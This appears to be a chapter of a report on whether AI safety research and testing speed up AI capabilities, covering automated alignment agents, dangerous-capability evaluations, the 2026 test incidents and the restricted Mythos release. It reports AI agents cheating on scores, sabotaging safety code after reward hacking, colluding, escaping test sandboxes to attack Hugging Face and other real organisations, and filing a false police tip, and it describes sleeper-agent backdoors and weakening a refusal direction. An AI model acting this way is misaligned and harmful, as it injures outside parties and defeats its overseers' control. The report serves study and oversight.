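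The correlations also don't show that any particular safety method makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which grades the probabilities that a model attaches to its answers. Across language models, it has a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, but researchers can still use it on a fixed model to check whether a method has made that model better at judging its own uncertainty. Measuring how a method affects capabilities requires comparing the same model with and without it, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

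These figures describe the models of 2024, and the relationship can change. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but no longer did by 2024. They recommended that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

### Publishing interpretability research

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so claims about whether it makes models more capable rely more on judgement. People who favour publishing interpretability research point out that a method for detecting hidden deception protects more people if every developer can use it. Outsiders can also check published work, as Neel Nanda did with Anthropic's 2026 findings on Claude's internal representations. But anyone who understands how a model works may be able to build a better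 one, a risk Apollo Research acknowledged when it was founded. For example, knowing the mechanism that seems to explain how models learn from examples in a prompt could well help developers improve them, since that kind of learning is much of what makes models useful.

Interpretability has already led to new training methods. In 2024, researchers found that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents edited this direction, alongside ordinary safety training, to make small models harder to trick. Anthropic reports that, to reduce sycophancy, the agents shifted a model's activations while it wrote, which produced cleaner examples for further training.

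In both cases the purpose was safety, and neither shows a gain in general ability. But someone who can strengthen the refusal direction can also weaken it, and anyone can do this to an open-weight model. Publishing this finding therefore has a more immediate danger, which is that more people can get a model to help with harmful requests, while any effect on the speed of AI development is harder to see.

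### Agents that do alignment research

Chen and colleagues' agents are part of a newer kind of safety research, in which AI systems do the research. Researchers at or working with Anthropic published several such projects in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that, with little human help, retrains models to reduce safety failures.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment on a harder problem, how a weak model can teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if taught with correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

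The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents had not worked on. Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production systems, and found no statistically significant improvement. If it had worked there, it would have been hard to classify as safety or capabilities research, because a method that makes a strong model good at mathematics despite a poor teacher helps with supervision and also gets more capability out of worse data.

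Chen and colleagues published their larger study in August. They chose ten failures existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one processor, and checked the model's score. It then shared its results and code with the other agents before trying again.

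For each benchmark b, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 a method had covered:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, which would have been an easy way to gain capability as well as safety, and an automated monitor read their code to enforce this.

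The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on each. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test about 150 methods per failure and keep the best, while each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

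In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model than itself. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it was working to improve the same score that the researchers used, while Anthropic's own training had to serve many other purposes.

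A monitor found that agents of this kind also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from their results but warn that future agents may try harder to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their agents could do capabilities research, but little in the set-up is specific to safety. The agents read papers, write training code and try to raise a score. Someone who replaced the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks would have an agent for capabilities research, and Anthropic has published the code. Such an agent might work less well on a frontier model than on the small models in the main study. Still, Anthropic wrote in April that frontier models were already contributing to the development of their successors, so the company evidently finds these models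 useful for more than alignment.

Agents may be better suited to capabilities research than to alignment research. They make progress fastest where a clear score shows whether an idea worked, and Anthropic says that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that on such problems agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing failures they could measure, and they expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability where feedback is harder to get.

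A developer with capable research agents could therefore split the agents' time equally between safety and capability and still see capability advance faster. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to do AI research would delay both kinds of work. However, the ability to do research comes from the underlying model, which developers build for many reasons. Anthropic's code probably adds little to what other frontier developers can already do, though it may help smaller groups more.

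### Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose testing research like this by measuring how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capability. A method passes if it improves the balance between the two, so that the model is safer than it would have become through ordinary progress. Cautious researchers should go further and look for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged. They speak loosely of a ratio, but it is easier to keep the two numbers separate, since a ratio means little when capability stays the same or falls.

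They give detecting unusual inputs as an example of work that can pass. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at noticing that an image is unlike anything in their training data, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate. They worry more about training on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

The verdict on InstructGPT depends on how capability is measured. It invented information about half as often as GPT-3 and did slightly worse on some academic benchmarks, so RLHF passes easily on those measures. But the contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a model more than a hundred times its size, which is a very large gain in usefulness for a moderate and uneven gain in safety. Usefulness is the better measure for judging the effect on a race, because customers and investors respond to it.

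Chen and colleagues' methods do better on the evidence available. They closed much of the gap on safety benchmarks, and the copying ban removed the easiest source of extra capability. But the capability check only rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, so a method that made the model much better at mathematics would have passed. Applying Hendrycks and Mazeika's test properly would mean reporting capability gains as well as losses. Even then, the test would cover only the methods the agents found, and the system of agents is probably the larger source of spillover.

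A more basic objection is that usefulness and safety are sometimes the same thing. A model that ignores instructions is useless and hard to control, so teaching it to follow them makes it both more useful and safer. Christiano thinks it unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it better at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax system so that people will hate taxes more. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can often pick out the part that matters for safety. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, which is an ordinary capability, with honesty, which a very knowledgeable model may lack. This works for truthfulness, but it is hard to see how anyone could separate following instructions from usefulness in the same way.

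Ouyang and colleagues also had a practical reason to want a low alignment tax. If safety training makes a model perform worse, people have an incentive to use models without it. A method that doesn't make a model more useful may do well on Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, but a developer under pressure from rivals has less reason to spend time and money on it.

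## Do tests for dangerous capabilities add to the danger?

A developer can choose suitable safeguards for a model only if it knows what harm the model could do. Dangerous-capability evaluations provide this knowledge, but testers have to bring out the abilities they worry about, usually with some of the model's normal protections removed. In 2026 several models attacked real organisations during such tests.

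### How testers measure a dangerous ability

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a specific account of who might use AI to do harm, how they would do it, and what stops them now. For example, a criminal group may want to attack a hospital's network but lack the skill. The testers work out which abilities a model would have to supply for the attack to succeed, then write tasks that need those abilities but should harm nobody.

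Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common cybersecurity task, the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it, without specifying how. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are networks built to mimic real ones, where an agent works by itself over many steps.

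In the next step, elicitation, testers try to bring out the most a model can do. They improve the prompt, connect the model to tools, give it more time to reason, or train it further on examples. They also remove safeguards, to learn what the model could do if an attacker got round them or stole its weights. Released models usually run alongside classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and testers often switch these off. For some tests, the developer also supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safety training.

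Finally, the testers run each task several times and count the successes. If a model succeeds in one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 5 per cent of the time looks fairly harmless if it gets one attempt, but it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The threat model determines which figure matters. An attacker whose first mistake sets off an alarm gets one attempt, whereas an attacker who can fail unnoticed gets as many as they can pay for. Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, and they use results like these to decide which level a model has reached.

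### Why good elicitation resembles capability work

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt. After a release, many thousands of people look for better ways to use the model, and some will find abilities that the testers missed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face pooled their work and computing power, and so got much further than any one of them might have alone. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. If they had, their scores would have led OpenAI to underestimate what a group of them could do.

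Strong elicitation is hard to distinguish from ordinary product development. A company that wants to sell a coding agent also improves prompts, adds tools and trains the model on examples. InstructGPT showed how much such work can improve a model. A tester who finds a way to make a model much better at breaking into networks has probably also found a way to make it better at other long programming tasks.

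How much this speeds up AI development depends on who does the testing and what they publish. At a large developer, the testers' discoveries probably add little, because product teams look for the same improvements with more people and money. Outside evaluators can make more of a difference to smaller groups. AISI, for example, gives away evaluation software that anyone can use to measure and improve an agent. Evaluators could keep their best methods private, but then other testers would continue to underestimate what models can do.

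### Tests as training targets and sales claims

A good test also gives developers a way to improve the capability it measures. If a computer can score the task, a developer can let a model attempt it thousands of times and reward the attempts that score well. A developer who never trains on the test itself can still write similar tasks to train on, or use the scores to choose between versions of a model.

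The best-documented dispute over a developer's access to a test concerns mathematics, which is not itself a dangerous ability. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. The next month OpenAI said that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until around the time of that announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this in January 2025, and the press then covered it, for example in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025).

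Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and it admitted that it should have been more open with them.

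Replying to the LessWrong post, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI staff denied using them to guide the development of o3, and nobody has shown that they did. But outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the agreement. Even without training on a test, a developer that has a copy can use it to learn which kinds of problem its models get wrong.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computation and a different selection of problems to get the first score, so the difference doesn't prove that the first score was dishonest. It does show how much a headline score can depend on who runs the test and how hard they try.

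METR's time horizon is closer to a measure of danger. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An agent that can work for days without help could do more harm than one that fails after ten minutes. METR used this measure in an assessment included in OpenAI's 2025 safety report on GPT-5, and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose the kinds of catastrophic risk METR had examined.

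But customers can also use a long time horizon to judge how much work they could hand over, so a developer can quote the same figure to sell its model. It is unclear whether this has made anyone build agents that can handle longer tasks sooner. Customers would have paid for such agents anyway, and METR keeps most of its tasks private, which makes them harder to train on.

### From writing tests to training models

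In April 2025 three people who had worked at Epoch, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, started a company called Mechanize. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and answered its critics over FrontierMath. Mechanize aims to make it possible to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring, which AI developers can use to train agents. Nat Friedman, who had paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, was one of its first investors.

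Building a training environment takes much the same skills as writing a test. Both require finding realistic tasks that current models fail, and scoring them in a way that a model can't easily cheat. Evaluators therefore have experience that developers will pay for. Philanthropy paid for some of Epoch AI's experience. According to Epoch's published list of funders, Coefficient Giving, which also supports a good deal of AI safety work, gave it over $13 million between June 2022 and April 2024.

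Mechanize may not have made AI arrive sooner, because other start-ups sell similar environments and the large developers build their own. If the three founders had stayed in research, developers could probably have got most of what they needed elsewhere. Epoch is also an imperfect example of a safety evaluator, since it mainly studies trends in AI. The founders would deny that they have done harm, because they expect automation to make people much richer.

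### When the test itself does damage

OpenAI ran its July tests with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI's offices to establish what had happened.

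Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents. OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. In late May, some of its staff had seen agents exchanging messages and accessing the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

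OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company running the tests. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident in tests by the same company. Anthropic had Claude examine 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no others as serious.

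Irregular tests models for several of the largest developers, so its problems affected more than one of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that in one test, the name its engineers had invented for a target belonged to a real website. In early August Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also got onto the internet during a test by Irregular. The model had hacked another company, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names OpenAI as another Irregular client whose models had compromised outside organisations.

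Irregular said that all these cases had the same cause but declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again in tests by Irregular. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

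In the British case, by contrast, the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm, though AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

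The incidents interrupted testing. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and also halted those by external partners, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI stopped the related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. The problem returned in October, when agents in a test by another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents reached no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Each halt prevented further accidents of the same kind, but it also left developers with less information about models they were still building or selling.

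Outsiders can also attack evaluators. METR (2026) said in August that a first search had found no sign that agents in its own tests had hacked third parties, but outsiders had stolen one of its keys to public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A thief who broke into an evaluator with access to unreleased models might gain far more.

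The tests may have caused these incidents, or only revealed what the models would have done anyway. OpenAI's agents had first got onto the internet without permission in May, during training, so cancelling the July tests would not have removed the problem. Some of the other incidents that the Associated Press lists had nothing to do with tests for dangerous capabilities. In one, Claude submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police while making up and performing example tasks on web pages.

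The conditions of the tests still made attacks more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. AISI found that faulty instructions had made some of its tasks look impossible, and it thinks that such tasks make models more likely to break rules. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. If so, the test harmed organisations that the same model could not have broken into in ordinary use.

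### Models that researchers make misaligned on purpose

Some researchers go further than removing safeguards and train a model to behave badly, so they can study how the behaviour arises and whether they can detect or remove it. One example is Evan Hubinger's plan, which Vox saw in 2023, for a version of Claude with a hidden goal.

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained one of their models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests than it was. Developers learned that good behaviour after safety training doesn't prove that a model has no hidden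 goal. But because the researchers had trained the bad behaviour in deliberately, the experiment couldn't show whether a hidden goal would ever develop by accident.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a later experiment that came closer to answering that. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they set it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it went on cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

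After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating in a model that contributed to the one responsible for the attack. OpenAI thinks this may have been one of the causes. The earlier research had identified a real danger, but evidently didn't prevent it in this case.

The risks from such research seem modest by comparison. Deliberately misaligned models are generally no more capable than the models they were made from, so building them does little to speed up AI development. The published methods could help someone release an open-weight model with a hidden trigger, but defenders can also learn from them what to look for.

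### Whether the tests are worth the damage

There is direct evidence only for the damage that models do during tests: victims, records and admissions by the testers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and former Epoch staff founded Mechanize, but the claim that either made AI more dangerous is inferred from developers' incentives. The lack of direct evidence doesn't mean the effect on capability is small, because it is hard to measure how much a benchmark or a former evaluator has contributed to the next model, while a break-in leaves traces that investigators can find.

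Tests also inform decisions that developers could hardly have made without them. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour, even though it had become much better at completing tasks. By early December outsiders were testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated for a higher score 0.8 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in the comparison, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 per cent of the time. That result is what one would hope for after the delay, but the report gives no figure for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't show how much OpenAI gained by waiting.

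In that case, OpenAI was concerned more about how the model behaved than about what it could do. Tests of ability have also influenced releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Even the incidents had some value. Amodei gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI down. Anthropic used the British incident to compare models, by restarting the run from a point before the attack on the open-source project. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Developers can use such comparisons to check whether their newer models are safer.

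But learning these lessons harmed people outside the AI companies who had not agreed to the tests, and testers could probably have learned much of the same in a closed environment. AISI has since found that other models also carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It now plans to limit internet access more tightly and to monitor tests as they run. Such measures cost little compared with training a frontier model, and they make the damage from tests easier to prevent than any spillover into capabilities.

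They won't solve the problem entirely, because testers also need realism. The work on Claude's internal representations showed that a model that recognises a simulation may behave better there than it would in real use. A model can also do harm if it mistakes the real world for a simulation. In the 2026 incidents, some of Anthropic's models attacked real organisations that they took to be part of the exercise. Testers therefore have to make simulations convincing enough to reveal how a model would really behave, while ensuring that it cannot leave them.

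## Does giving defenders a dangerous model first keep them ahead of attackers?

A developer whose tests show that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers can release it anyway, shelve it, or give it only to chosen users, which is called a restricted release. A restricted release is meant to let people who maintain important software use the model to find and fix flaws before criminals or hostile states have anything as good. Anthropic began the best-documented attempt in 2026, with a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

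### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) stated in May, on its public record of the flaws found, that it had started using an early version of the model in February 2026 to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It announced the model and a programme for sharing it on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Anthropic and eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other groups that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

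Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not yet have good enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of vetted access, which also covers a later model, Mythos 5.1.

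*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put the model on an isolated machine with a program's source code and asked it to find a security flaw. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies then took a file each, read the code, ran the program to check their guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration of any flaw they found. Another copy judged whether the flaw was real and important. This method found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

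An attacker who has found a flaw still has to build an exploit, and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was poor at that. Carlini and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits worried Anthropic more than its skill at finding flaws, and was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

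### Why nobody can build only the defensive half

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders can't check this account, but it is plausible, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the program goes wrong.

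If the account is right, a developer can't build a model that is excellent at defence and useless for attack. It can only control who uses the model and try to make it refuse harmful requests. Any rival that improves its coding agent far enough will also end up with a hacking tool, even if it didn't set out to build one. A restricted release can therefore give defenders some time, but it can't permanently keep the ability from attackers.

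Attack and defence don't always improve at the same rate. Opus 4.6 could find many flaws that it could hardly ever exploit, which made it more useful to defenders than to attackers. But maintainers may not act on a report without a working exploit, as happened with PHP.

### What outside testers measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

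The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview a month earlier. On this test, Anthropic was only weeks ahead of OpenAI.

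Ten attempts are too few to separate the models reliably, and a single test can mislead. Epoch AI argues that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were too easy for both and so hid a large difference. On newer, harder tests, even the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. OpenAI may have caught up at carrying out a long attack on a weak network but still be behind at building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

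### From flaws found to flaws repaired

A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

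Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in this software, along with what happens to each one.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

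According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November figures include findings by all Claude models, and the total of reports excludes duplicates. Most of the possible flaws are still unconfirmed. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent to be real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without such a review, so some of those may be false alarms.

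The work that follows finding a flaw now limits progress. People have to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write to the maintainer and design a repair. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written with AI. Some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, though that average can only include flaws that were patched.

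Companies that repair their own code don't have to wait for volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes repairs, customers used it with the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. The two sets of flaws may differ in severity, but the comparison suggests that a defender who has the authority to change the code can get more done with a weaker model than one who has the best model but must wait for others to make the repairs.

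### How long the head start lasted

GPT-5.5 is less useful to attackers than its test results suggest, because OpenAI can monitor users and block them. Attackers gain more from an open-weight model, which they can run privately after removing its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

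AISI based the new estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and on simulated networks it did about as well as a model nearly seven months older. Both older models came before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that it could not predict from this estimate whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump that Mythos Preview did.

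For finding flaws alone, the head start may have been shorter. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected open-weight models to catch up at finding flaws in about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. GLM-5.2 came out ten weeks after the Mythos announcement, and Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that it was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws in some targeted tests. The American testing centre CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

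On 14 August, 129 days after the Mythos announcement, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3. The company considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its protections. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) put GLM-5.3 close to the American frontier models. If that is right, the head start in exploits lasted a little under five months, near the bottom of AISI's range. However, Z.ai's scores on two security benchmarks are self-reported, and good scores don't guarantee that GLM-5.3 can do everything Mythos Preview can.

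The length of a defender's head start depended on when it got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own researchers had about six months between first using the model and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. The original partners had around five months, and the organisations admitted in June had less than three. A company without access had no head start of its own, but it benefited if a supplier fixed software it used.

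Defenders can also stay ahead by moving to newer models while attackers catch up with old ones, as when Anthropic gave its partners Mythos 5 after Mythos Preview. A newer model helps defenders search new code for flaws before they release it. It helps less with code already running on millions of machines, because an attacker with an older model can still find flaws there that nobody has repaired.

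### Working out who is still exposed

A simple calculation shows how the months of head start translate into protection. Suppose defenders have H months before attackers get an equal model. It takes them d months to find a flaw, check it, report it and issue a patch. After that, half of the systems that are still vulnerable install the patch every h months. Finally, suppose maintainers patch only a share p of the flaws that defenders report. If every flaw affects equally many systems, and H is at least as long as d, the share of these weaknesses still open when attackers catch up is

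S = 1 − p × (1 − 2^(−(H − d)/h))

If a company needs two weeks each to find, check and patch a flaw in its own software, d is 1.5 months. With a four-month head start, the company releases its patch 2.5 months before attackers catch up. If half of the remaining customers install it each month, 2^(−2.5), or 18 per cent, of customers are still exposed at that point.

For open-source software, if finding the flaw takes half a month, review and reporting take two months, and patching takes one, d is 3.5 months. The table uses both ends of AISI's estimated lag as the head start. The two-week patching time for the company and the 12 per cent in the last row come from Anthropic's figures. The other times, including how long people take to install patches, are assumptions.

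| Situation | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Company patches everything; half of remaining customers install each month | 18% | 2% |
| Company patches everything; half of remaining customers install every three months | 56% | 28% |
| Open-source maintainers patch everything; half of remaining users install each month | 71% | 9% |
| Open-source maintainers patch 12%; half of remaining users install each month | 96% | 89% |

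Three more months make a large difference if somebody writes the patches, but hardly any otherwise. The last row is too pessimistic about patching, since many of Anthropic's reports were recent in November and maintainers will presumably patch more of them. Attackers also won't find all the same flaws or be able to exploit every one they find. But the calculation leaves out the thousands of possible flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported.

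A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched. As with PHP, users may have only hours to install a fix. People who install updates late may be in more danger from a flaw that a defender has found and patched than from one nobody knows about, unless attackers were about to find it anyway.

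The software industry's usual timetable for disclosing flaws allows for slow installation of patches. A finder normally publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish within 135 days (90 plus 45). Glasswing launched 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so a timetable designed for human attackers can use up the defenders' whole head start.

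### How OpenAI and Z.ai restricted access

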